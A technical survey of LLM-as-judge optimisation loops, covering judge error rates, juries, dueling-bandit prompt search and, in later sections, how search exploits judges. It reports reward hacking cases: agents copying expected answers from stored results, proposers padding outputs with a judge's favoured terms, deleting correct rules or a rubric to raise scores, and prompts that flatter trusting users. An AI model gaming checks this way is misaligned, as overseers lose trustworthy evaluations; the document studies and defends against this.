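Explicit criteria helped little on their own. A rubric covering accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning changed agreement with people on MT-Bench by −1.0 to +2.2 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. Combining the rubric with reasoning and the two-order rule worked better, raising agreement from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Claude's preference for Markdown rose slightly, to 0.73, so a judge can agree with people more often without losing a particular preference. Soumik recommends putting both texts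 in the same format before judging them.

The evidence on reducing self-preference is mixed. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length first. But Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of a benefit once they controlled for question difficulty. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* suggests using one model family only for judging, but warns that some of the bias may remain because different families train on much of the same data.

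Developers can also test their own judge, but they need to add each feature to the better text as well as the worse one. Adding invented citations to the worse answer raised the median accuracy of Lukassen and colleagues' decision models from 66% to 81%, which made the models look like better judges. Median accuracy fell to 41% when the citations were added to the better answer.

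## How judging errors accumulate over many rounds

Even a judge with no consistent bias towards length or style makes random mistakes, and over a long search the harm from these can outweigh the gains from its correct verdicts. Late in a search, most candidates are worse than the current version, so the judge has many more chances to accept a bad candidate than a good one.

### How many accepted candidates are better

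Let q be the share of candidates that are real improvements, and let a be the probability that the judge is right about any pair. Suppose all other candidates are worse than the incumbent. In each round, the loop accepts an improvement with probability qa. It accepts a worse candidate, which is a *false acceptance*, with probability (1 − q)(1 − a). The share of accepted candidates that are real improvements is therefore

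qa / (qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)).

Suppose each candidate has a 10% chance of being an improvement (q = 0.1) and the judge is right 80% of the time (a = 0.8). On average, 100 rounds produce 10 improvements and 90 regressions. The judge accepts 8 of the improvements and 18 of the regressions, so only 31% of the accepted candidates are better than the text they replaced.

If all gains and losses are the same size, the text ends up ten steps worse than it began. It improves on average only if qa > (1 − q)(1 − a), which simplifies to a > 1 − q, where q is the share of candidates that are improvements and a is the judge's accuracy. The judge must therefore be right more than 50% of the time when half the candidates are improvements, and more than 90% of the time when one in ten is. It can be less accurate if false acceptances do little damage, as is likely when most of its mistakes are on close pairs.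 In the one-in-ten case, 82% accuracy is enough if the average loss is half the average gain.

Few papers report q. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), an automated research loop kept 54 of 100 versions, which suggests a q of about one half. Three of the 46 discarded versions were deliberate reruns to measure noise. But the 100 versions came from 12 short runs, and improvements become rarer as the incumbent gets better, so q would probably be lower in longer runs.

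For the same reason, a loop with a poor judge eventually stops making the text worse. As the text deteriorates, improving it becomes easier and q rises. In this model, the loop settles where q = 1 − a. With an 80% accurate judge, that is the quality at which one candidate in five is an improvement. A text that starts above this level will tend to get worse.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which kind of mistake the judge makes. In *SLMJury* (2026), where small models checked answers one at a time, 60% to 65% of the three best judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers. A loop with q = 0.1 is far more sensitive to wrong acceptances than to missed improvements. Over 100 rounds, a judge that accepts 90% of improvements and rejects 80% of regressions lets through 9 improvements and 18 regressions. A judge that accepts 80% of improvements and rejects 90% of regressions lets through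 8 improvements and 9 regressions.

Loops that use test scores have a similar problem, because a score from a limited number of questions is partly luck. According to *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), n questions can only resolve differences of about √(v/n), where v is the per-question variance of the difference between two versions' results. With v = 0.1, 100 questions can resolve a difference of about 3 percentage points. *PACE* (2026) reports false acceptance rates of 30% to 100% for loops that kept any version with a higher score. Running a statistical test before each replacement prevented most of these false acceptances, although the experiments used only one model family and one proposer.

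Stricter tests also reject real improvements. *ScienceClaw* (2026) calculates the effect for a loop that tries each change on two problems. The lenient rule accepts a change if more results improve than get worse, and the strict rule requires both to improve. If a change has no real effect and each result has a 10% chance of rising and a 10% chance of falling, the lenient rule accepts it 17% of the time and the strict rule 1%. If a change has a 50% chance of improving each result and a 10% chance of worsening it, the lenient rule accepts it 65% of the time and the strict rule only 25%. *AutoScientists* (2026) limits the burden of stricter testing by repeating a test only when the gain is less than twice the normal variation between runs.

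### Asking twice

The two-order rule requires both answers to agree. If their errors are independent, the judge accepts an improvement with probability a² and a regression with probability (1 − a)². In the example, the loop accepts 6.4 improvements and 3.6 regressions, so it now gains on average.

The rule leaves 32% of pairs undecided, and Lee and colleagues' loop judges these again, up to three times in total. In this model, retrying raises both counts by 42%, to 9.1 improvements and 5.1 regressions. The share of accepted candidates that are improvements stays at 64%, so the loop accepts candidates faster but its verdicts are no more reliable. A retry has the same effect as testing a new candidate, except that the proposer doesn't have to write one.

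If the judge makes the same mistakes in both orders, the rule achieves nothing. The loop again accepts 8 improvements and 18 regressions, at twice the cost. Between these extremes, the result depends on the correlation ρ between the errors:

P(both right) = a² + ρa(1 − a), and P(both wrong) = (1 − a)² + ρa(1 − a).

The table shows the results of 100 rounds with q = 0.1 and a = 0.8.

| Rule | Improvements accepted | Regressions accepted | Net change |
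|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 8.0 | 18.0 | −10.0 |
| Both orders, independent errors | 6.4 | 3.6 | +2.8 |
| Both orders, independent errors, up to three attempts | 9.1 | 5.1 | +4.0 |
| Both orders, correlation of 0.5 | 7.2 | 10.8 | −3.6 |
| Both orders, identical errors | 8.0 | 18.0 | −10.0 |

A correlation of 0.22 is enough to cancel the average gain. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports much higher correlations when the same judge is asked repeatedly about pairs from LLMBar, a deliberately difficult test. They were 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges. A majority vote of five raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

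Swapping the order should reduce the correlation between errors, because position bias pushes the two answers towards different texts, but some shared error remains. Yang and colleagues report that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts after a swap. The best judge in their study was right 90% of the time on that test, so independent errors would have produced conflicts on at least 18% of pairs. The two-order rule is poorly suited to a judge that is often wrong but rarely contradicts itself, because it will miss most of that judge's mistakes.

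### Drift, cycles and older versions

A loop that compares each candidate only with the latest incumbent can't detect a series of small losses. Suppose it accepts ten candidates, each 0.1 worse than the last on the Bradley-Terry scale. A judge that follows that model prefers the worse text 47.5% of the time at each step. The ten losses add up to 1.0, so if the judge compared the newest text with the one from ten rounds earlier, it would prefer the older one 73% of the time.

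A loop can therefore save an old incumbent, compare it with the current one every ten rounds or so, and restore the old one if it wins. *RRSI* (2026) uses a similar safeguard with scores. A new version must score at least S* − δ, where S* is the reference score and δ is the normal variation between runs. This allows for bad luck in a single test but stops many small losses from accumulating.

Requiring a candidate to beat several past incumbents also helps reduce cycles, because it can't win just by happening to do well against the latest one. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) tested this with programs that fight each other in the game Core War. Training new programs against the last ten opponents instead of only the last one reduced three-way cycles by 77%. These cycles came from the game itself, as in rock-paper-scissors, so cycles caused by a judge's errors may respond differently. *Beyond Static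 Evaluation* (2026), also on games, adds each new champion to the set of opponents and confirms it with 20 games per opponent instead of the usual three.

Rankings by judge models also improve when each model is compared with more opponents. Xu and colleagues, who studied non-transitive verdicts in AlpacaEval, compared every model with every other and fitted Bradley-Terry strengths. The resulting ranking matched human rankings slightly better than one based on comparisons with a single baseline, by 1.4 points on one measure of correlation and 4.2 on another, when both methods corrected for length.

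None of this corrects a consistent bias in the judge. If the judge favours longer texts and the description has grown from 30 words to 60, the 30-word version will lose to the 60-word one by a wider margin than any version in between.

### Measuring accuracy on the loop's own pairs

To find out whether a judge is accurate enough, a developer needs pairs with gold labels. The number required for a margin of error E at 95% confidence is about

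n = 1.96² × a(1 − a) / E².

For an accuracy of 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 pairs. The same labels give an estimate of q. If 25 of the 246 candidates are improvements, q is about 10%, with a margin of roughly 4 points.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates a judge's accuracy separately for good and bad outputs. In a loop where a tenth of the candidates are improvements (q = 0.1), the 246 pairs include about 221 regressions, enough to measure the false acceptance rate to within about 5 points. The other 25 or so pairs are improvements, too few to measure the judge's accuracy on improvements to better than about 16 points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take nearly 2,500 pairs in total.

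The pairs should come from both early and late rounds of the loop itself, because the judge's accuracy varies with the task and with how close the two texts are. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends labelling a random sample of the items in the study and tuning the judge on different data. Otherwise, a judging prompt that happens to suit the labelled pairs will look more accurate than it is.

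### The Prompt Duel Optimizer

A single wrong verdict does less damage if the search keeps many candidates and combines all the comparisons between them. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) does this for prompts. Its method, Prompt Duel Optimizer (PDO), treats the search as a *dueling bandit* problem, in which an algorithm can make only a limited number of comparisons and must choose which options to compare next.

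PDO starts with a pool of 20 or 50 prompts and counts how often each one beats each of the others. From these counts it calculates a range of plausible win rates for every pair. If a prompt has won 3 of 4 duels against another, there is a 19% chance that it is the weaker of the two, assuming that all win rates were equally likely beforehand. After 30 wins in 40 duels, the chance is below 0.1%.

Each round has four steps:

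1. PDO finds the prompts that could plausibly beat the most others. For each of these, it draws a random win rate from the plausible range for every opponent, and picks the prompt that wins the most of these simulated contests.
2. It considers the opponents that the chosen prompt doesn't clearly beat, draws new random win rates, and picks the opponent with the best draw.
3. Both prompts run on the same inputs, and the judge compares the outputs in random order.
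4. PDO adds the results to its counts.

This method, Double Thompson Sampling, mostly compares prompts that might be the best. In rounds 10 and 20, PDO also replaces the ten weakest prompts with rewrites of the strongest. After 30 rounds, it returns the prompt that beats the most others.

Wu and colleagues tested PDO on 16 sets of reasoning problems. Among methods that use no correct answers, it had the highest accuracy on 13 of them. One rival, SPO, keeps only its current best prompt and replaces it when a new prompt wins a majority of three votes. The test was uneven because PDO made 750 comparisons per run and SPO made about 60. To isolate the benefit of choosing pairs carefully, a separate experiment, on answering search queries, compared PDO with a search that chose pairs at random. After 15 rounds, PDO's prompts scored 0.04 to 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale.

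The table shows how the results depended on the judge. Judge accuracy is how often the judge picked the correct answer when two prompts gave different ones. The third column gives the final rank of PDO's preferred prompt in a separate test with 20 prompts of known accuracy.

| Task | Llama 3.3 judge's accuracy | Rank of preferred prompt | PDO's accuracy | Best other method | Claude 4.5 judge's accuracy |
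|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking seven objects | 89% | 2 | 64.1% | 54.3% | 98% |
| Web of Lies (a logic puzzle) | 85% | About 2.5 | 94.2% | 86.1% | 99% |
| Geometric shapes | 59% | 6 to 8 | 59.8% | 65.0% | 87% |

With a perfect judge, PDO found the best prompt within four rounds. On the geometric shapes task, PDO with the Llama judge did not reach the top five even after many comparisons. Independent errors should have averaged out, so the judge probably made similar mistakes repeatedly. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge instead, PDO outperformed SPO on this task.

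An optimiser can also give less weight to less reliable judgments. When two prompts gave the same answer, the judge had to compare their reasoning, which was less reliable. Counting such a win as 0.7 to 0.3, instead of 1 to 0, often helped PDO find good prompts more steadily.

### Duel-Evolve

*Duel-Evolve* (Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to answers to a single problem. One model both writes and judges the answers. Duel-Evolve uses all comparisons so far to estimate each answer's Bradley-Terry strength and the uncertainty of each estimate. It then compares answers that might be the best and shows the model some of the strongest, with their estimated strengths, so that the model can base new answers on them.

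Duel-Evolve has the judge compare each pair in both orders and ignores conflicting verdicts. A wrong verdict that passes this check lowers the better answer's estimated strength but usually leaves it in the pool, where later comparisons can correct the mistake. Duel-Evolve stops considering an answer only when an optimistic estimate of its strength is below a cautious estimate of the leader's.

With Duel-Evolve, Gemma 3 4B reached 94% accuracy on 150 multiple-choice mathematics problems, at least 20 percentage points higher than with any other method. Its accuracy rose from 57% to 90% in the first ten generations. Gemma 3 27B solved 37.4% of 99 programming problems with Duel-Evolve, over 12 percentage points more than with Feedback Descent or GEPA.

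These results are strong evidence that a model can use its own comparisons to find better answers, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from pooling. Karlekar and colleagues compared the methods by number of generations, but Duel-Evolve wrote 12 or 40 answers in each generation, while Feedback Descent's algorithm writes one per round. In the programming test, the judge also saw the results of running each program on a few public examples, so it didn't rely on its own judgement alone. Simply choosing the best of many independent programs by comparison did better in that test than Feedback Descent.

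Karlekar and colleagues warn that Duel-Evolve will amplify systematic biases, such as a preference for confident answers over correct ones.

### Juries

Different judges might make different mistakes. If nine judges were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right 98% of the time. The loop in the first example would then accept 9.8 improvements and only 1.8 regressions in 100 rounds.

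Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The effective number of independent votes is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ = 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar judges could exceed 2.6. The table compares the majority's accuracy with that of the best judge and with a prediction for independent errors. In the first two tests, judges decide how two sentences are logically related. In the third they choose between two explanations, and in the fourth between two chatbot answers.

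| Test | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Prediction for independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

When all nine judges agreed on MNLI, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these cases may be ambiguous, because the gold label is the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed. But RewardBench has definite answers, and the judges' errors were just as correlated there.

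Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The most similar pair on MNLI was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. Different types of model also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident mistakes by a decision model, which writes no text. Three language models repeated them in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 if their errors had been independent.

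Giving better judges more weight is a natural improvement. Qian and colleagues do this without gold labels by adding a number dₖ for each judge to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = σ((sᵢ − sⱼ) / dₖ).

When two texts differ in strength by 1, a judge with d = 0.5 picks the better one 88% of the time, and a judge with d = 2 picks it 62% of the time. The method finds the strengths and values of d that best fit all the verdicts, so judges with inconsistent preferences get less influence. On summaries, it raised the correlation between the jury's ranking and human scores from 0.494 to 0.505. Gemma 2 9B, the best of the eight judges, reached 0.504 alone. A jury is still useful if nobody knows which judge is best, but testing the judges on 246 labelled pairs might be a cheaper way to find out.

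*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) goes further and selects and weights judges separately for each text, using a trained model's predictions of their reliability. Such weights can only help if at least one judge is right. In Kohli's tests, standard weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote's performance and the performance predicted if judges' errors were independent. Qian and colleagues note that their method can't detect a bias that most judges share, because without labels a consistent but biased majority looks the same as a correct one.

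### What theory guarantees

A loop with one incumbent can succeed even with a very unreliable judge, under certain conditions. El Bakkali El Kadi, Bouftini and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization*, analyse a search that takes a small step in a random direction and keeps the new point if a single noisy comparison favours it. They assume that quality changes smoothly and that the judge is right with probability at least ½ + p on every pair, however close the two points are.

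In each round, the expected gain is then at least

0.80 × p × α × slope − Lkα² / 2,

where α is the step size, L limits how quickly the slope can change, and k is the number of dimensions that affect quality. The first term is the benefit of a judge that is right more often than wrong, and the second is the cost of steps that overshoot. Halving the step size halves the benefit but divides the cost by four, so sufficiently small steps always bring progress until the slope is nearly zero.

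This is consistent with the rule that the judge's accuracy must exceed 1 − q. On a smooth slope, reversing a very small step almost exactly reverses its effect, so about half of all such random steps are improvements. That puts q close to one half, so an accuracy just above 50% is enough.

The search needs a number of comparisons proportional to k / (p²ε²) to bring the average slope down to ε, where k is the number of dimensions that affect quality and p is the judge's margin over chance. A judge that is right 60% of the time therefore requires nine times as many comparisons as one that is right 80% of the time. The total number of dimensions doesn't affect the count. An earlier estimate for one language model with 355 million weights put k at 207 on a particular task.

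A second result allows the judge to become less reliable as two points get closer in quality. The judge now gives a confidence with each answer, and the search adds up many independent answers about each pair. The number of comparisons grows in proportion to k²/ε⁴, so halving the target slope ε takes 16 times as many comparisons instead of four times as many.

El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues prove only that the search reaches flat regions on average, and these may be far from the best solution. Neither their proof nor Lee and colleagues' theorem carries over directly to text, because a proposer can't make arbitrarily small changes to it. Repeated answers from one judge are also far from independent, and a judge that consistently prefers longer text can do worse than chance on some pairs.

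## How search over text exploits a judge

A search can exploit a judge's mistakes without changing any model's weights and without any model intending it.

### The 2024 studies

Before 2024, researchers had mostly studied reward hacking during training. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) looked for it in a loop that edited 23 college application essays. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, acted as both author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the author rewrote it. Three people then scored each version using the same rubric, without seeing the earlier rounds.

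With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose far above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving according to both the judge and the human raters. GPT-4 also overrated its essays, but by less, and its human scores rose towards the end.

A second GPT-3.5 judge, which saw each essay without the conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. If the essays had exploited a fixed weakness in GPT-3.5, this judge should also have overrated them. The shared conversation therefore seems to have caused much of the inflation. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores also grew when author and judge both saw three earlier rounds instead of one, but it was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers of rounds. A loop can avoid this inflation by starting a new conversation for every comparison.

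Each revision automatically replaced the previous one, so selection played no part in these results. According to Pan and colleagues' summary, another 2024 study of similar loops, *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, found that tweets a model refined for engagement also became more toxic.

### How selection finds rare mistakes

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows with a small numerical example how selection alone can exploit a judge. In the example, a model can write only five outputs, and the judge overrates the two rarest.

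| Output | Chance of writing it | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The search generates n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. It returns output e whenever e appears at least once among them, which happens with probability 1 − 0.995ⁿ. The next table is calculated from these numbers.

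| Candidates written | Chance of ending with e | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 4% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 39% | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The first few candidates improve quality, but after that quality falls while the score keeps rising. A developer who tested this judge on ordinary outputs might notice nothing wrong, because the judge correctly ranks a, b and c, which make up 96% of them. A judge that compared outputs instead of scoring them would choose the same winners if it had the same preferences.

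A judge's mistakes about common outputs do harm with far fewer candidates. In a second version of the model, the judge gives its highest score to output a, which is worthless. Letting this judge choose between just two candidates lowers average quality from 0.31 to 0.18.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the rise and fall in quality as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods and proposes hedging, which means relying less on the highest scores. According to Wahi, tuning the amount of hedging requires an independent measure of quality, and under some conditions more selection only helps. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, evaluate selection by how often its output would win a comparison. They find that well-tuned selection achieves the best possible win rate but remains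 open to reward hacking, and propose a variant that provably removes this weakness. Their analysis covers a single round of selection with a learned reward model, whereas a comparison loop also generates new candidates in response to the judge.

### What the rationale adds to the risk

If the proposer sees only verdicts, it can find a judge's weakness only by trial and error. A rationale can reveal the weakness directly. For example, if the judge writes that exact figures make a bottle description more convincing, the proposer may invent one, such as "survives 10,000 drops".

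PrefPO's proposer gets even more information about its judge. Singhal and colleagues give it that round's exchange with the judge and also let it draw on the judge's hidden reasoning through the OpenAI interface. This helps the proposer interpret the criticism, but it also reveals the judge's criteria.

A search can discover a judge's preferences without such help. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that flagged contract violations and explained each one. A judge model compared these explanations with reference explanations and gave great weight to certain standard terms. The proposer rewrote the system's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed passage full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no better at identifying violations. Wahi reports that nothing in the earlier edits had shown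 that the judge was sensitive to these terms. A rationale that mentioned a missing term would have made the shortcut easier to find.

*Textual Self-attention Network* (2025) argues the opposite, that models can easily game a single number and that written feedback represents human preferences better. That may be true when the feedback describes the task well, but the paper doesn't measure it. None of the studies here ran the same loop with and without rationales to compare how much each version exploited its judge, so we don't know how much risk rationales add.

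Exploits in text are easier to read than exploits in weights. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026), Biddulph and Carroll ran the prompt optimiser GEPA on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one task, a model linked words into a chain, such as "rock", "roll" and "dice", and then criticised its own links. A judge model read this criticism before grading the chain, so the first model could gain marks by claiming that every link was sound.

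In another task, the reward favoured agreeing with users who trusted AI advice. One optimised prompt told the model to check each user's history, confirm the suspicions of trusting users and reject those of sceptical ones. Across the three tasks, most prompts that caused frequent hacking explicitly stated the strategy. Models trained by reinforcement learning to hack at similar rates mentioned the strategy less consistently in their written reasoning.

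Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete the instructions to hack from the prompt. This generally reduced hacking and improved true performance, because the useful instructions remained. Sometimes the deletion missed a phrase that indirectly encouraged hacking. Reading the prompt may also miss an exploit that the model used before the search began, because the prompt doesn't need to include instructions for it.

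### Prompts that game their criteria

Singhal and colleagues measured a milder kind of exploitation, which they call *prompt hacking*, where a prompt adds restrictions that the task doesn't require in order to make a pass more likely. In one case the task required at least 50 sentences, and TextGrad's prompt specified exactly 65. The resulting text does meet the criterion, but the extra rule may make it worse in ways the criterion doesn't measure.

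The PrefPO paper compared PrefPO with TextGrad on the 148 writing tasks of IFEval-Hard. It also tested PrefPO-Minimal, a version in which the proposer is told to make as few changes as possible.

| Measure | TextGrad | PrefPO | PrefPO-Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts flagged for gaming the criteria | 86% | 37% | 31% |
| Length compared with the original prompt | 14.7 times | 4.7 times | 2.2 times |
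| Increase in repeated three-word phrases | 11.7 points | 4.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Tasks passed in all 20 runs | 84.5% | 82.4% | 75.7% |

One task was to write a poem about two people meeting in a coffee shop, with a specified question as the last line. TextGrad's prompt grew to 4,002 characters, including a ban on apostrophes and accented letters and an instruction to check the character code of the final question mark. PrefPO's prompt had 350 characters, and both prompts passed every run.

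Another judge model, GPT-4.1, flagged the prompts, assessing each one three times and taking the majority verdict. It also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, including one that only asked for an answer in English. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but such errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 37% and 86%.

No person checked the gaming labels. Sixteen employees of Distyl AI, which developed PrefPO, rated only how readable, well specified and easy to maintain the prompts were. They rated prompts from ten tasks without knowing which method had written them. PrefPO's prompts averaged 3.5 out of 6 and TextGrad's 2.6, but the raters agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4.1 also rated PrefPO's prompts above TextGrad's, and the original prompts above both.

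Singhal and colleagues suggest that comparisons lead to more cautious edits than scores do. They also point out that TextGrad keeps revising the same prompt, which gives restrictions more chances to build up, whereas PrefPO rewrites a losing prompt from a pool. They did not test these explanations separately. The second could account for much of the difference in length, since the averages include intermediate prompts and many of PrefPO's had probably been rewritten only a few times.

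### Failures in production loops

Wahi's field report covers several months of automated prompt optimisation for contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment. In one early prototype, the judge rated codebases from 1 to 5, and the proposer rewrote the judge's own prompt to bring those ratings closer to reference ratings.

One candidate prompt replaced the rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote prose with no ratings, and the software reading its replies silently filled in a 3 for each missing rating. The original judge had given too many 4s and 5s, so a constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings on average. The measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop promoted the broken prompt. A person discovered the problem later.

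For example, if the reference ratings for three codebases are 2, 3 and 4, a judge that rates them 4, 4 and 5 has an average error of 1.33. Rating all three 3 reduces the error to 0.67, even though those ratings don't show which codebase is better.

In another case, agents passed all 47 tests of contract analysis by copying the expected answers from a folder of earlier results. Without the stored results and file tools, the pass rate was 68.1%. Across six sets of tests, agents that could read the answers always scored 100%, while those that couldn't scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. Removing the tools may explain part of the difference, because some agents without tools timed out while trying to open a file that their prompt told them to read.

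A third failure began with wrong labels. A program that converted reviewers' comments into labels marked some contracts as compliant even though the reviewers had described violations. When the system correctly reported that one contract lacked required tax clauses, the test counted this as an error. The proposer then deleted the correct tax rules from the prompt, and the score improved.

Wahi sorts eleven kinds of failure into four classes.

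| Class | Source of the fault | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Judge bias | The judge's own assessment | It praised code that silently discarded errors. It failed a system that had found an illegal 36-month contract term but had not flagged a stray semicolon. |
| Harness and metric failures | The software around the judge | It replaced missing ratings with 3s. It crashed on correct answers in an unexpected format. |
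| Ground-truth errors | The labels | They marked contracts with violations as compliant. One required the system to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. |
| Reward hacking | The behaviour of the system or the proposer | Agents copied stored answers. A proposer filled explanations with the judge's preferred terms. |

The deleted rubric resulted from a fault in the software, the copied answers from the agents' access to files, and the lost tax rules from faulty labels, so a perfect judge would not have prevented them. The explanations full of standard terms are the clearest case of a search exploiting the judge itself.

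The judge's own bias was still large in some cases. One program kept reserving memory without releasing it, which would eventually make it crash. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, but a human expert gave it 1. A proposer that optimised code against this judge could improve the naming and comments while leaving the memory fault in place.

### Trying to repair the judge

Wahi also tried to correct the judge's generous ratings by changing its prompt. The table shows six rounds of tests on 54 codebases, with reported percentages converted to counts of exact matches.

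| Round | Change | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for server code with memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for interface code with similar leaks | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score instead of after it | 28 | 0.57 |

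The rubric changes in rounds 2 to 5 brought no clear progress. In round 6, Wahi kept the wording of the rubric and changed only the output order. Exact agreement was 9.3 percentage points higher than in round 5 and 5.6 points, or three codebases, higher than with the original rubric.

Wahi infers that restricting what a judge can do works better than giving it advice. The evidence is limited, because each result comes from one run, and rerunning an unchanged test typically changed the result by up to one case. Only 15 of the 54 codebases have human ratings, and a model calibrated on those ratings labelled the rest. Wang, Zhang and Choi also found, in the tests described earlier, that older judges giving scores were usually more accurate without written reasons.

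The search also overfitted the judge's instructions to the small sample used for tuning. One prompt matched 80% of the labels on the 15 codebases in that sample, but only 51.9% on all 54.

### PROCTOR's safeguards

Wahi's remedy, a system called PROCTOR, treats the judge's opinion as advice and divides the work so that no component can both propose a change and apply it. A typical round has five steps:

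1. A model called the Critic reads the failed training cases and explains what went wrong, but it may not write prompt text.
2. The proposer drafts a small change to the prompt.
3. A program rejects the change if it adds more than one example, makes more than two edits, tells the system to use files or other tools, or breaks the required format. The limit on edits is higher when the Critic calls for a restructuring.
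4. A judge model called the Teacher assesses whether the change is clear, can be carried out and should work on new cases.
5. The Orchestrator, the only component with tools, applies the change and reruns the training cases. If the pass rate falls, the change does not stay in its current form.

The program's rejection stands even if the Teacher would approve the change. The Teacher handles questions that a simple program can't settle, such as whether a new rule is general or only fits the test cases. Suppose a proposer adds a maximum contract length of 24 months. The limit should hold for other contracts if it comes from a legal standard, but it may not if the proposer chose it because three failed cases happened to exceed 24 months. The rule's wording could be the same either way, so the Teacher has to consider where the rule came from.

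PROCTOR also restricts what the models can access. The agents under test run without file access, and the Critic, proposer and Teacher never receive the held-out cases. The Orchestrator records only the overall pass rate on those cases, so the proposer can't copy details from them. PROCTOR doesn't hold out any cases from sets with fewer than 20.

The last safeguard is a *canary case*, a test that a system working properly should fail. For the bottle shop, it could be a question about what the bottle is made of, with the wrong answer, "glass", stored as correct. A system that reads the product facts will answer "steel" and fail, while one that answers "glass" has probably seen the stored answer. The idea came from the faulty contract test about the full stop, which had exposed the copied answers. In the framework paper, Wahi cautions that passing a canary case is a reason to investigate, not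 proof of cheating, and that canary cases should not count towards the main quality score.

### What the safeguards caught and missed

The field report lists 13 interventions in about 50 rounds of optimisation.

| Reason for intervention | Count | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after a change | 6 | The Teacher had approved all six changes. One cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. |
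| Change told the system to use tools | 3 | The program rejected it. |
| Change added too many examples | 2 | The proposer's own instructions allowed three examples, but the program allowed one. |
| Placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 | This was the deleted-rubric case. |
| System passed an impossible case | 1 | This exposed the copied answers. |

The total overstates what the automatic safeguards achieved. Wahi counts the deletion of the rubric as a rejection, although elsewhere in the report the loop promotes that change and a person catches it. The two rejections for extra examples came from a mismatch between PROCTOR's rules, so they are weak evidence that the program stopped harmful changes.

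The six harmful changes that passed the Teacher show that a judge can't reliably predict the effect of a prompt by reading it. Running the tests caught these changes, but testing uses far more tokens than any other check. In one run on 100 cases, diagnosing, writing and reviewing the change took about 15,000 tokens, while the tests took about 45 million.

That run also provides the best evidence that an improvement carried over to new cases. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain is only two cases. None of the safeguards was triggered during the run.

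Rerunning the tests does not catch a shortcut that fools the judge marking them. The explanations full of standard terms raised the pass rate, so PROCTOR's final check would have accepted them. Scores on held-out cases would probably have risen too if the same judge had marked them. The framework paper acknowledges that new cases can reveal memorisation but miss a shortcut that fools the judge on every case. The field report lists no mechanical remedy for a judge that misranks the severity of faults or insists on particular wording.

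The proposer can also exploit the Teacher's feedback. After a rejection, it receives the Teacher's objections and can revise the change, with up to three attempts. A change that passes on the third attempt may be better, or it may only be closer to what this Teacher accepts. Limiting the number of attempts reduces this risk but does not remove it.

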